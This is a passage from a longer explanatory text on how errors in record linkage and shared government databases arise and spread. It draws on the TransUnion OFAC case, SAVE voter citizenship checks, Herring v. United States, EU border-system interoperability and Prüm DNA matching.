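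*False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of links that are false. A program generates artificial records that resemble the real ones, and the agency mixes them into one of its two databases. Any link to an artificial record must be false. Suppose an agency adds 2,000 artificial records to 20,000 real ones, and the software links 50 of the artificial ones. Since there are ten times as many real records, it has probably made about 500 false links among those. If it made 5,000 links to real records in total, the false discovery rate is about 10%.

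In tests on data where the true matches were known, estimates of the false-link rate based on artificial records were off by about 15% of the true rate on average, while the linkage software's own estimates were off by between 20% and 200%. In one test on Italian data, 70% of fastLink's links were false. The estimate from the artificial records was 64%, and the estimate from fastLink's own probabilities was 13%.

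The method can also badly underestimate the rate of false links. In simulations for *FlexRL*, 51% of the links made by a package called fedmatch were false, but the estimate from the artificial records was only 8%. The method assumes that an artificial record is as likely to be falsely linked as a real stranger's record. A program that generates people one at a time probably won't produce many convincing twins, or fathers and sons with the same name, so an agency whose false links are mostly between relatives could get an estimate that is too low.

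False links also distort an agency's later analyses of its data. *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, false links shrink an estimated effect in proportion to their share of all links. If a training scheme raises earnings by £1,000 a year and 20% of the links between trainees and tax records are false, the linked data will show a gain of about £800, because a fifth of the tax records belong to the wrong people. The 2025 paper had tested the same problem with a simulated effect of 20. With an estimated 9% of links false, the analysis gave 20.3. With 39% it gave 12.2, almost exactly what the formula predicts, and with 75% it gave 1.8, when the formula predicts 5. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the error fairly well, but its size only roughly.

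A stricter cut-off reduces false links but tends to exclude people with common details, because their records are harder to match with certainty. The results may then no longer apply to them.

### A name-only comparison with a sanctions list

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whom TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had linked to a list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list, and American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on it. In 2002, TransUnion began selling businesses an extra check with its credit reports. Software compared only the customer's first and last names with those on the list, and if both matched, TransUnion added an alert.

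In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. His credit report carried the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on a terrorist list. His wife bought the car in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day, but the copy it sent omitted the alert, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. TransUnion disclosed the alert in a second letter a day later. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico, and TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

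The report contained enough information to rule Ramirez out. It named the two listed men he supposedly matched. One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, while Ramirez was born in 1976, according to the appeals court opinion that TransUnion (2020) filed with its petition to the Supreme Court. The salesman refused to check further.

A name alone is very weak evidence of a match when almost no customer is on the list. Suppose one customer in a million is listed, and one in 10,000 of the others shares a first and last name with someone who is. A million credit checks would then produce about one correct alert and 100 false ones. There are still reasons to search broadly. Doing business with a listed person is usually illegal, so missing a match is serious, and the list can be incomplete, since it gives only a partial birth date for one of the two men. But TransUnion could have allowed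 for missing birth dates and still suppressed an alert when the dates it had were decades apart.

In 2010 another appeals court had already upheld a jury award against TransUnion over the same product. The court that heard Ramirez's case said the company had nevertheless kept using "problematic matching technology", according to the National Law Review.

A jury awarded the 8,185 people more than $60 million, and the appeals court approved about $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to four. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the majority held that those people had suffered real harm. It accepted that "potential match" was not technically false, but said that being labelled a potential terrorist did much the same damage as being labelled a terrorist. The Court compared an alert that stayed on file to a defamatory letter left in its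 writer's desk drawer. The other 6,332 people could not sue for damages over the accuracy of their files, because no business had received their alerts during the period the case covered.

The comparison fits the harm that had already occurred better than it fits the risk of future harm. Credit reporting companies keep files to sell reports from them, and this one had sent out reports on nearly a quarter of these people within seven months. The majority considered that risk but did not find it sufficiently likely that the company would send out the remaining alerts. It said a court order to prevent future harm might still be available if the risk is imminent and substantial, but a person has to know the alert exists before asking for one.

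## Stale records

A stale record was correct when it was made but has since become wrong. Suppose Elena moves to the United States as a student in 2012 and applies for a Social Security number. A clerk correctly records that she is not a citizen. She becomes one in 2019, but nobody updates the file. A search in 2025 may correctly match the file to Elena, but anyone who relies on it will think she is still not a citizen.

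The entry ban that came up with Anna's fingerprints had never applied to her, so an auditor could catch the mistake by comparing the file with the original paperwork. Elena's file would pass the same audit because it still matches the form she filled in. Only a newer record, such as her naturalisation certificate, shows that the file is out of date. A correction to her file also has to give the date she became a citizen. Officials were right to treat her as a foreigner in 2015, and they need the date to tell which of their later decisions to reopen.

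Stale records often produce errors in one direction. Many foreigners become citizens, but few citizens give up their citizenship. An old record that lists someone as a citizen is therefore usually still right, while one that lists someone as a foreigner may well be wrong.

### How many records are stale at once

A simple rule gives the size of the problem:

number of stale records = changes per year × average delay before update

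If 800,000 people change status each year and each file takes two years to update, 1.6 million records are stale at any time, one for each person who changed status in the past two years. This calculation, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds as long as the number of changes and the delay stay roughly steady. If nobody updates the files, the total grows by 800,000 a year.

A few very long delays can account for nearly all stale records. Suppose 90% of those 800,000 files take a month to update and the other 10% take 20 years. The average delay is 0.9 × 1/12 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 years, so about 1.66 million records are stale. Only 60,000 of them are files that take a month to update. An agency that looked at a typical update would see a one-month delay and might conclude that it had no problem.

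Each copy adds its own delay. If a recipient refreshes its copy at fixed intervals, a change takes half an interval on average to arrive, so the FBI's four-hourly updates to Homeland Security's database add about two hours. With 800,000 changes a year, a two-hour delay means about 180 more stale records than in the original, while a copy refreshed once a year would have 400,000 more. If another institution made its own yearly copy of that copy, it could have a further 400,000. If someone emails a spreadsheet once and never replaces it, it keeps getting staler for as long as people use it.

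The rule counts records, but a stale record does no harm until someone relies on it. A new use for an old database can therefore cause harm even if the records don't change.

### Social Security data and the voter rolls

The Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which government agencies use to check people's citizenship and immigration status. Until 2025 they used it mostly to check immigrants who had applied for public benefits. Election officials could use it too, but they had to pay, search for one voter at a time and supply the voter's immigration number, which voter registration forms don't include.

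In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give states free access to citizenship data for checking their voter rolls. The Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on 15 May, and a new version of SAVE, the department's system for checking citizenship, went live a week later. Officials could now search by Social Security number, check citizens born in the United States, and upload a whole voter roll at once. A deputy at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of the department that runs SAVE, later told activists that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica.

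Social Security data is often out of date for naturalised citizens, because they don't have to report their new status until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who got a number at 25 and became a citizen at 32 might have no reason to contact the agency until retirement. Such decades-long delays account for most of the average delay. The department knew about the problem. Sooknanan (2026), the federal judge in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, quotes internal documents from July and September 2025 warning that inaccuracies in the data "could cause incomplete or false results".

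Her opinion also describes how a search works. An election official uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE sends them to the Social Security Administration, whose system reports whether each detail matches and returns a code for citizenship. If the code shows that the person is a citizen, the search ends. If it suggests that the person is a foreigner and SAVE has an immigration number for them, SAVE searches other federal databases, and a staff member reviews the responses before SAVE returns an answer. Without an immigration number, the search stops and SAVE prompts the official to supply one.

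Homeland Security naturalises people, so it holds some of the most accurate records of who has become a citizen. But a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search those records without an immigration number, which staff can't always find. SAVE could therefore find a stale record but not the department's correct one.

SAVE can also make false matches. Many states collect only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number, and two former Social Security officials told ProPublica that people with the same name could be mistaken for each other.

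### What happened to the voters SAVE flagged

Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 possible noncitizens in November 2025. One of Lennon's staff had helped the second person on the list register to vote at his naturalisation ceremony. In January the state sent a revised list without 41 of the 74 names. In St. Louis County the number of flags fell from 691 to 133, a drop of 81%.

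Missouri had acted on the first lists before checking them. The secretary of state's office told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while it reviewed their cases. The St. Louis city election board refused on its lawyer's advice, and about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House, saying there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

The lists were wrong even though Homeland Security had already corrected them once. In early November, USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were citizens, and it attached new results, which Missouri used for its county lists. Homeland Security then gained access to passport data, which is more current for some people born abroad, and a voter whom SAVE had flagged in October came up as a citizen in a later search. The county lists were out of date within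 weeks, but clerks kept working from them until January.

Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. State officials sent the names to counties without reviewing them, and a spokesperson said their office was not an investigative agency. Many clerks then wrote to the flagged voters, who had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registrations.

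The state could have done an easier check using files from the Texas Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driver's licence. The state neither consulted those files nor told counties to, but some counties did so anyway. Potter County found proof of citizenship for three of its nine flagged voters, and Travis County, which includes Austin, found it for 11 of 97. An independent investigation that came up in the court case put the Travis County share at a quarter, according to The Washington Times (2026).

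Reporters surveyed the Texas counties with flagged voters and got data from 97 that had checked licence records or sent notices. More than 5% of the people flagged there had proved they were citizens. This is a minimum, because people who didn't reply may also be citizens. Denton County, for example, established the status of only 26 of its 84 flagged voters, and 12 of those 26 were citizens. Between 14% and 83% of the county's flags were therefore wrong, depending on how many of the other 58 people were citizens.

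The Missouri percentages are much higher, but they count everyone whom newer data cleared, whether or not that person answered a letter. Missouri had also run the search on about 6,000 voters it already had some reason to suspect. That group probably contains many naturalised citizens, who are the people most likely to have stale files.

SAVE did find real errors. The other 14 people in Denton County whose status became clear had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. Nobody noticed these mistakes until the SAVE search prompted the county to check its own forms.

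### The government's defence

Homeland Security's strongest evidence is that SAVE flags few people. By late August 2025, SAVE had identified 96.3% of the voters it checked as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens. Later, seven states with a total of about 35 million registered voters reported roughly 4,200 noncitizens, or about 0.01%. The check therefore confirms the citizenship of the great majority of voters without requiring them to do anything.

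But SAVE can flag a small share of voters and still be wrong about many of them. Suppose a state has a million voters, of whom 10,000 are citizens with stale Social Security files and 100 are noncitizens. If the later checks clear 99% of the stale files and catch every noncitizen, SAVE will flag 200 people, or 0.02% of the roll, and half of those flags will be wrong.

In the August figures, SAVE could not find or classify 3.1% of voters. That is 31,000 per million, compared with 400 per million flagged as noncitizens. The states' agreements with the department require officials to take further steps in these cases too, and to ask the voter for proof if SAVE still can't confirm citizenship. A state that followed its agreement exactly could send far more letters to unclassified voters than to flagged ones.

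Manual review gives staff a chance to notice a conflict between an old Social Security code and a newer immigration record, but they can compare only the records that the search has found.

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledged that the system can't always find the latest information about people born abroad. He said that states decide how to use the results. In court, federal lawyers said there was "zero basis" to assume that state officials wanted to remove large numbers of citizens carelessly. The officials may well not have wanted that, but Homeland Security still left the checking to the states, Texas left it to its counties, and many counties left it to the voter.

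Asking the voter has merit, because someone with a naturalisation certificate at home can settle the matter in a day. But failing to reply then counts as evidence against the voter. Frank Phillips, who runs elections in Denton County, removed the people who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but feared that some of them were eligible. Broderick said that people SAVE identifies as noncitizens are also referred to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation.

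### The court rulings on SAVE

The League of Women Voters and a privacy group sued in September 2025. Four naturalised citizens in Texas gave sworn statements, which the government did not dispute. Two had kept their voter registrations by sending proof of citizenship. The other two had lost theirs and had not regained them when they gave their statements.

Government lawyers argued that calling a former foreigner a current one was nothing like calling someone a potential terrorist, the label in the TransUnion case. Sooknanan replied that this argument bordered on the absurd, because a noncitizen who registers or votes may be committing a crime. In June 2026 she set the new system aside. She held that the agencies had broken the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act by sharing the data, and had launched the system without the public notice the law requires. The government had argued that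 immigration laws from 1986 and 1996 authorised the sharing.

She did not rule on the plaintiffs' claim that the data was too inaccurate to satisfy the Privacy Act, because her other findings were enough to decide the case. Her ruling therefore leaves open how stale a record can be before it is unlawful for an agency to use it.

The Justice Department said it would keep defending SAVE, according to OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is* (2026). In September, less than two months before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the administration use the system for now, as CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports.

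### Who pays for a stale warrant

The Supreme Court considered the consequences of a stale record in *Herring v. United States* (2009). In July 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to the sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator there asked the county's clerk whether Herring was wanted. The clerk found no warrant and phoned neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed an active one. Officers followed Herring and arrested him. They found methamphetamine in his pocket and, in his vehicle, a pistol he could not legally own because of an earlier conviction.

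Meanwhile the Dale County clerk looked for the paper warrant and could not find it. The court had recalled it five months earlier, but nobody had updated the sheriff's database. She phoned Coffee County at once, but the exchange had taken 10 to 15 minutes and the officers had already made the arrest.

Herring argued that the courts should exclude the drugs and the gun as evidence because the police had no valid ground for arresting him. The justices disagreed, five to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that excluding evidence is worthwhile only when it deters misconduct, and that the deterrence must outweigh the harm of letting guilty people go free. An isolated, negligent mistake in another county's records did not meet that test. Deliberate or reckless conduct could meet it, and so could repeated or systemic carelessness, but the clerks had testified that they remembered no similar mix-up.

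Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the threat of losing evidence does make negligent people more careful, just as the threat of being sued does. Police forces choose how to run their databases and could check them more often. She also argued that growing reliance on linked databases made errors more dangerous, and that innocent people arrested because of careless record-keeping would suffer most. They have little chance of winning damages when the arresting officer acted in good faith.

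The majority's exception for systemic errors is hard to use because a person under arrest has no easy way to find out how many of a neighbouring county's warrants are stale. Dale County could have counted them, but the decision gave it little reason to. An innocent person has no incriminating evidence to exclude, so the dissent's remedy helps that person only if it makes police keep better records.

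Coffee County could have prevented this arrest by waiting for the clerk to find the paper warrant. A rule like Homeland Security's, which requires staff to confirm a warrant with its owner, gives the police a little more work at every arrest. Under the rule in *Herring*, the few people whose warrants are out of date bear a much heavier burden.

### A police report that outlived a court order

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested an innocent 38-year-old father of two, identified only as Nick, for soliciting a child online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the lead officer relied on a face recognition result instead of fully investigating the crime. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) puts Nick's financial cost at $45,000. A court also separated him from his daughter for a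 time.

A judge later ordered the case expunged, which means that agencies must destroy or seal their records of it. Corrections often fail to reach copies held elsewhere, and here a police report remained despite the court order. The report had wrongly treated Nick as the offender from the start, and after the order it was also out of date, because police no longer had the right to keep it as an ordinary record. Somebody who found it could correctly match it to Nick, learn that police had arrested him for a child sex offence, and have no reason to suspect that a judge had ordered the case expunged.

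The officer stayed off the local list of police whose honesty prosecutors doubt. A spokesperson for the state attorney's office said that officers generally go on it for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". The majority in *Herring* similarly distinguished misconduct from carelessness. That distinction is defensible, since a careless officer can still be a truthful witness. But if institutions face few consequences for careless errors, most of the harm falls on the people whose records are wrong.

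### Expiry dates and revalidation

One remedy is to put an expiry date on records that are likely to change, such as addresses and immigration status. Birth dates don't need one. If 5% of the records of some kind go out of date each year and nobody updates them, about 10% are wrong after two years and 40% after ten. An agency that could tolerate one wrong record in ten would set these records to expire after two years.

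Another remedy is periodic revalidation, in which the originator checks each record at fixed intervals and renews or corrects it. Suppose an agency holds 20 million files on foreigners, and 800,000 of them become citizens each year. If it checked every file once a year, a change would go unrecorded for six months on average, and the number of stale records would fall from 1.6 million to 400,000. But 96% of the checks would find nothing to correct, and clerks might start renewing files without looking. Checking the oldest files more often would save work, because recent immigrants usually have to wait years before applying for citizenship. If an automatic notice at each naturalisation updated the file within a week, only about 15,000 records would be stale at any time, though staff would still have to clear the existing backlog.

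The main objection to expiry is that it removes records that institutions still need. If the warrant for a murder suspect who has hidden for 15 years lapses because a clerk forgot to renew it, the next officer to stop the suspect will let them go. Expiry could also remove people from watchlists too soon, although the opposite mistake is to leave them on for too long.

An agency can answer much of this objection by letting the authority to act expire while keeping the record. An officer who found an expired warrant would still see it, but would have to phone the issuing court before making an arrest. In Herring's case, one phone call between two counties exposed the mistake. Calling would prolong the roadside stop, and the officer would risk losing a suspect if nobody answered the phone at night.

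Expiry also helps only if recipients treat a missing entry as missing information. If Elena's old immigration code expired and left a blank, SAVE might classify her as unknown instead of foreign, and an election official following the state's agreement could still ask her for proof of citizenship.

Deletion can even hurt the person who asked for it. If Nick sued over his arrest, the police report could be his best evidence of how officers came to suspect him. Sealing the report and giving him a copy would preserve that evidence while hiding it from officers who later search his name.

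## Federated queries, copies and the reach of an error

Sealing a police report does little good if other institutions already have copies. How much a correction fixes depends on how the institutions have linked their databases, and there are four basic designs. To compare them, suppose that 20 countries share records of entry bans, and that one record is the file in which a clerk put Anna's fingerprints under Maria's name.

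In a *central store*, all 20 countries write to one database and search it. Anna scans her fingers at an airport, the database compares them with every stored set, and the officer sees Maria's ban.

With *exported copies*, the originator sends its file to the other 19 countries, and each searches its own copy. Officers can keep working when the connection to the originator fails. In a survey for the European Court of Auditors' *EU information systems supporting border control* (2019), more than half of the border guards said they had at some point had to decide, without consulting the databases, whether to let someone in.

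An *index of pointers* holds only the data needed for a search, such as a fingerprint template, and a reference to the originator's file. An officer who finds the reference in a search then asks the originator for the file.

In a *federated query*, one search goes to several databases that stay under separate control. Each system compares Anna's fingerprints with its own records, and the officer sees all the answers together.

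| Design | Where the error sits | Who can see it | What one correction at the source repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | In one shared record | Every authorised user | Every later search |
| Exported copies | In the original and 19 copies | The users of each copy | Only the original, until each recipient updates its copy |
| Index of pointers | In the file, the index or both | Everyone who searches sees that a file exists, but only those who request it see the ban | The file, for every later reader, but not a wrong entry in the index |
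| Federated query | In one country's database | Anyone whose search reaches that database | Every later search |

These corrections don't change what officials have already written down. An officer who notes the ban in a case file, or refuses Anna a visa because of it, creates a new record. If officials routinely save the answers to federated queries, they end up with exported copies that nobody updates.

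Real systems mix the designs. The Schengen Information System (SIS) holds alerts from most European countries on wanted people, entry bans and stolen documents. At the time of the 2019 audit, Denmark, Finland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Slovenia searched the central database directly, while most other countries searched national copies. The copies should match the original, but evaluators had found discrepancies in Poland and France. If a correction reached the central database but not the French copy, an officer in Copenhagen could admit a traveller while one in Paris still saw the old alert.

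### One search of five databases

Police call a database match a hit. Suppose an officer searches five databases at once, and each returns a false hit in 0.3% of searches for people who aren't in it. For someone who is in none of the five, the chance that all of them correctly return nothing is 0.997⁵, or about 98.5%, so about 1.5% of such searches produce at least one false hit.

Suppose police run 10,000 searches, and 100 of the people they are looking for are in one of the databases. The software finds 98 of them. About 148 of the other 9,900 searches return a false hit, so only about 40% of the 246 searches with a hit have found the right person. With a single database, the figure was 77%.

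The example assumes that errors in the different databases are independent. If the databases held photographs of the same people, their errors would cluster, as they do within a single gallery.

It also makes a more important assumption, that the four extra databases contain none of the people police are looking for. If each of the five databases held a different 100 of these people, the search would find 490 of them and return a false hit in about 142 cases. About 78% of hits would then be right, slightly more than with one database. Adding a database lowers the share of correct hits when it brings in many strangers and few of the people police want. This is a reason to let officers search only the databases relevant to their task.

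A stricter joint threshold would also reduce false hits. Keeping them to 0.3% of searches across all five databases would require a rate of about 0.06% in each. There would then be about 30 false hits, and if the software found 95 people instead of 98, 76% of hits would be right. Police might accept missing three more people in a burglary case but not in a search for a murderer.

If the databases use different software, each operator would have to set its own threshold to match the agreed error rate. Police could instead act only on people who appear in the results from two databases. That would remove nearly all the false hits if the errors were independent, but it would also miss all 100 people in the example, since each is in only one database.

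### Confirming a hit with the originator

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is the FBI's shared database of wanted people, missing people and stolen property. Under its operating manual, excerpted in Texas DPS's *Technical Contractor Employee Certification Reference Documentation*, a hit alone does not give police probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. The agency that ran the search must ask the agency that entered the record whether the data are accurate and up to date. A confirmed hit may be enough for an arrest.

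The US Department of Justice requires this confirmation before any official action based on an NCIC record, such as arresting someone or seizing stolen property. The originator has ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour to answer a routine one. According to Nlets' *General Information*, a guide to the network that carries these messages, a request is urgent if the hit is the only ground for holding a suspect. The originator, or another agency acting for it, must be available at all hours.

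The exported copy an officer sees may be out of date. Confirmation makes up for this, because the decision to arrest then depends on what the originator finds in its own files. Bennie Herring's arrest shows what can happen when officers don't wait for the originator's answer.

The check is much less effective against an error that the originator doesn't know about. If police obtain a warrant because of a false face match, the originator will truthfully confirm that the warrant is valid. The arresting officer may then be more confident, although nobody has looked at the photographs again.

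The rule for foreign warrants is stricter. According to the FBI's *NCIC TOU 21-3* (2021), a notice to users, police cannot arrest someone solely because of a hit in the Foreign Fugitive File. For a Canadian record, they have to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to confirm the hit and start getting a US extradition warrant. For records from other countries, they contact the US bureau of Interpol.

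### The EU's shared identity system

In 2019 the European Union adopted two regulations to make its border, visa, asylum and police databases work together. Besides SIS, these databases include Eurodac for asylum seekers and irregular migrants, the Visa Information System and the new Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings by short-stay visitors from outside the EU.

The regulations provide for four main components, described on the website of eu-LISA, the agency that runs these databases. An officer enters a person's details once in the *European Search Portal*, which sends the query to every database the officer is allowed to use. The *shared biometric matching service* compares fingerprints and faces across the databases. The *common identity repository* stores names, birth dates and travel document details, with one file for each person. The *multiple-identity detector* stores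 links between records that may describe the same person.

This system combines three of the designs. The portal runs federated queries, and the identity repository is a central store. For police, the repository also works as an index of pointers. Their search first shows only whether a record exists, and they must then follow a legal procedure to get the file from the original database.

The detector gives each link a colour. A yellow link means that two sets of data are similar but differ significantly, so an official has to examine them, according to a European Union progress report. The official then turns the link white if both identities belong to one person who has a legitimate reason for the difference, or green if they belong to two people with similar details. A red link marks suspected identity fraud. eu-LISA describes it as "confirmed" fraud, but EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection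 supervisor, says it requires only grounds for suspicion, not proof.

Much of what happens to Anna depends on the official. If she applies for a visa under her own name, the matching service will find her fingerprints in Maria's file, and the different names will produce a yellow link. An official who looks up the original paperwork may discover the clerk's mistake. One who relies on the fingerprints may conclude that Anna has been using two names and turn the link red. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, warns that asylum applicants with mistakes in their records may be suspected of lying about their identity, which makes the rest of their claim less believable. A green link would correctly record that Anna and Maria are different people, but someone would still have to remove Anna's prints from Maria's file.

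These checks also take time. If the detector produced a yellow link for one in 1,000 of 300 million files, and each link took 20 minutes to examine, officials would need 100,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work for one person. Officials could work faster by trusting the fingerprints. Before the EU adopted the plans, FRA (2018) addressed the quality of manual verification in an opinion on them.

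The matching service has been running since 2025. The search portal and the identity repository started on 12 June 2026, along with a new version of Eurodac that can process faces as well as fingerprints, according to eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation*. Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) reports that Eurodac malfunctioned that day during a system update.

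Other parts are late. The EU has postponed ETIAS, a travel permit for visitors who don't need a visa. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, reported in October that it had no start date and was unlikely to launch that year. The Council of the EU (2025) left the multiple-identity detector to a plan for the period after 2026. The detector was still under development in March, according to Biometric Update's *eu-LISA positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026), and eu-LISA expects the whole system to be fully operational by 2027. Officials have therefore been able to search across databases since June without the component meant to flag conflicting identities.

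### Chance DNA matches between countries

The best figures on false matches between national databases come from DNA. The Treaty of Prüm, which seven European countries signed in 2005 and the EU turned into law in 2008, lets police search one another's DNA databases automatically. *Forensic DNA Profiles Crossing Borders in Europe* (van der Beek, 2011) describes how this worked in the Netherlands, where van der Beek ran the national DNA database.

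Each country makes its eligible profiles available in a separate Prüm database, which may be a copy of part of the national one. To run a search, the software sends a profile to another country in an encrypted email. Software there compares it with that country's Prüm database and sends back the result, which both countries can see. The result shows only whether there is a hit. To learn whose profile it is, police have to make a legal request.

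A DNA profile records a person's variants at certain places in the genome, called loci. The more loci two profiles have in common, the less likely they are to match by chance. But DNA from a crime scene is often degraded, and laboratories in some countries test different loci. Under the Prüm rules, a match at only six loci is enough.

Tully and Pope (2014), in *Statistical Study*, estimated for the British government how many chance matches to expect if Britain joined. They used the formula

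expected chance matches = *n* × *N* × *P*

where *n* and *N* are the numbers of profiles in the two databases and *P* is the probability that two strangers match at all the loci compared. For example, if *P* is one in 100 million, comparing 20,000 crime scene profiles with a million people will produce about 200 chance matches.

The first exchange would compare all of Britain's unsolved crime scene profiles with the databases of other countries. The middle column of the table shows the total of the estimates for 12 countries. The last column shows the share of matches that had proved true in France and the Netherlands.

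| Loci that match | Chance matches expected for Britain | Share of matches that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 870 | 26–38% |
| 7 | About 80 | 82–94% |
| 8 | About 4 | About 98% or more |
| 9 or more | Almost none | About 98% or more |

The formula had predicted real results fairly well. It predicted 259 chance matches between French crime scene profiles and the German database, where the actual number was 211, and 57 between French profiles and the Dutch database, where it was 51.

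Requiring eight matching loci would avoid nearly all the chance matches, but if the French and Dutch percentages held for Britain, it would also lose between 700 and 1,800 true matches. As a compromise, Tully and Pope suggested that Britain share its shorter profiles too, but follow up matches at six or seven loci only for the most serious crimes, and only after retesting the DNA. They expected about 14,000 true matches from the first exchange, or roughly 15 for every chance match, which is a strong argument for taking part.

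Retesting matters because a six-locus match can look convincing but be false. In one Dutch case, crime scene DNA matched two people in the German database at six loci, but further tests showed that it came from neither.

Two databases can also produce weak matches even if each is reliable on its own. The German database held more than 600,000 profiles with eight loci, but Dutch laboratories did not normally test one of the eight, so most comparisons could use only seven. When Tully and Pope compared profiles in the British database with those abroad, they expected 4,110 chance matches at seven loci with Germany and 130 with France. The same problem probably explains the German figure.

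Efforts to catch missed matches can produce many false ones. The Prüm software also reports near matches, which differ at one locus, in case a laboratory has made a mistake. By July 2011 the Dutch had received 3,676 near matches with six matching loci, more than a third of all their matches. Only one is known to have been real. Near matches with nine or ten matching loci were much rarer, and some exposed errors.

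A 2024 regulation, Prüm II, will extend the exchange to photographs of faces. According to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026), face searches are due to start in mid-2027 through a central router, and the first reply will again show only whether a record exists. Experience with DNA is an imperfect guide to face searches, because a laboratory can often settle a doubtful DNA match by testing more loci, while nobody can recover detail that a blurred photograph never captured.

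### Searches between allies

Immigration authorities in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) also compare fingerprints. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, one country sends another a set of fingerprints without a name, and the two exchange personal details only if there is a match. Public accounts describe this procedure but include little information about how often the matches are wrong.

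Withholding the name protects people who don't match anyone, but not a person whose record comes up by mistake, because the false match prompts the other country to send that person's details.

The United States now wants more direct access to other countries' databases. *Roadmap for interoperability* reports that the US is asking countries whose citizens can visit without a visa to let American authorities automatically search fingerprints and photographs held by their police. Countries that haven't agreed by 31 December 2026 could lose visa-free travel, and the European Commission is negotiating a framework agreement. In Germany, the searches would probably cover a police database with records on 5.4 million people and nearly eight million photographs. Allies also share watchlists, under what Statewatch describes as dozens of American agreements.

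### The case for linking and the case against

The argument that linking databases reduces error has four premises:

1. Separate databases contain errors that nobody can see by looking at one database alone.
2. Linking brings together the records of each person, so conflicts between them become visible.
3. An official investigates each conflict and finds out which record is wrong.
4. The originator corrects that record, and because each person has one file, everyone sees the correction.

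The argument that linking spreads error also has four:

1. Every database contains some false and stale records.
2. Linking lets more officials find those records, and compares each person with more strangers.
3. Officials who receive a record from elsewhere know less about it than the originator does, but trust it anyway.
4. Corrections travel more slowly than the original records, or not at all.

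The first two premises on each side can all be true. A link that lets an official notice a conflict also lets that official act on a mistake. The two sides disagree mainly about whether somebody investigates and whether the correction then reaches everyone who has the record.

There is good evidence that linking databases reveals hidden facts. The Dutch found a typing error in a DNA profile because of a near match with a profile from another country. Officials can see in Eurodac when an asylum seeker has already applied elsewhere in Europe. The European Court of Auditors found that SIS hits on other countries' alerts almost tripled between 2013 and 2017, while the number of alerts grew by only about half. The count does not show how many hits were correct, but it suggests that officials were finding much they would otherwise have missed.

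Keeping databases apart also has drawbacks. France interpreted the law as forbidding it to check airline passenger lists against SIS, so its checks of those lists would miss a terrorism suspect known only to another country's police. FRA also notes in its opinions on biometrics that linked systems could help trace unaccompanied children who go missing after entering the EU. Such a search works best soon after the disappearance, because the risk of a wrong match rises once a child's fingerprints or photograph are more than five years old.

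The evidence that anyone then corrects the errors is much weaker. Since 2017, eu-LISA has run monthly automatic checks on SIS. At the time of the audit, these produced about three million warnings of possible problems in 82 million records, and the number was not falling significantly. Only the country that entered a record could correct it, and eu-LISA could not make it do so. Data protection rules also stopped eu-LISA from seeing the individual alerts, so it couldn't tell whether one month's warnings were the same as the previous month's.

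The auditors also found errors spreading from one system to another. Some SIS alerts had a first name in the surname field or lacked a full date of birth. A border guard searching for a name could get hundreds of results, most of them false, and had to check each by hand, which made a real match easier to miss. When officials compared passenger lists with SIS, the same incomplete alerts wrongly marked many passengers as suspects. The airline's data might contain only a name and a flight number, so neither record had enough detail to rule the passenger out.

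Fingerprints would prevent many of these false matches, though only ten countries said they were ready to use fingerprint searches when SIS first offered them. But fingerprints also make the remaining errors harder to challenge. A traveller who shares a name with a wanted man can show a different date of birth, while Anna has no such easy way to disprove her match.

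## How a possible match becomes an identification

A match usually starts as a possibility. By the time an official acts on it, several people may have described it to one another, and each description can leave out some of the doubt.

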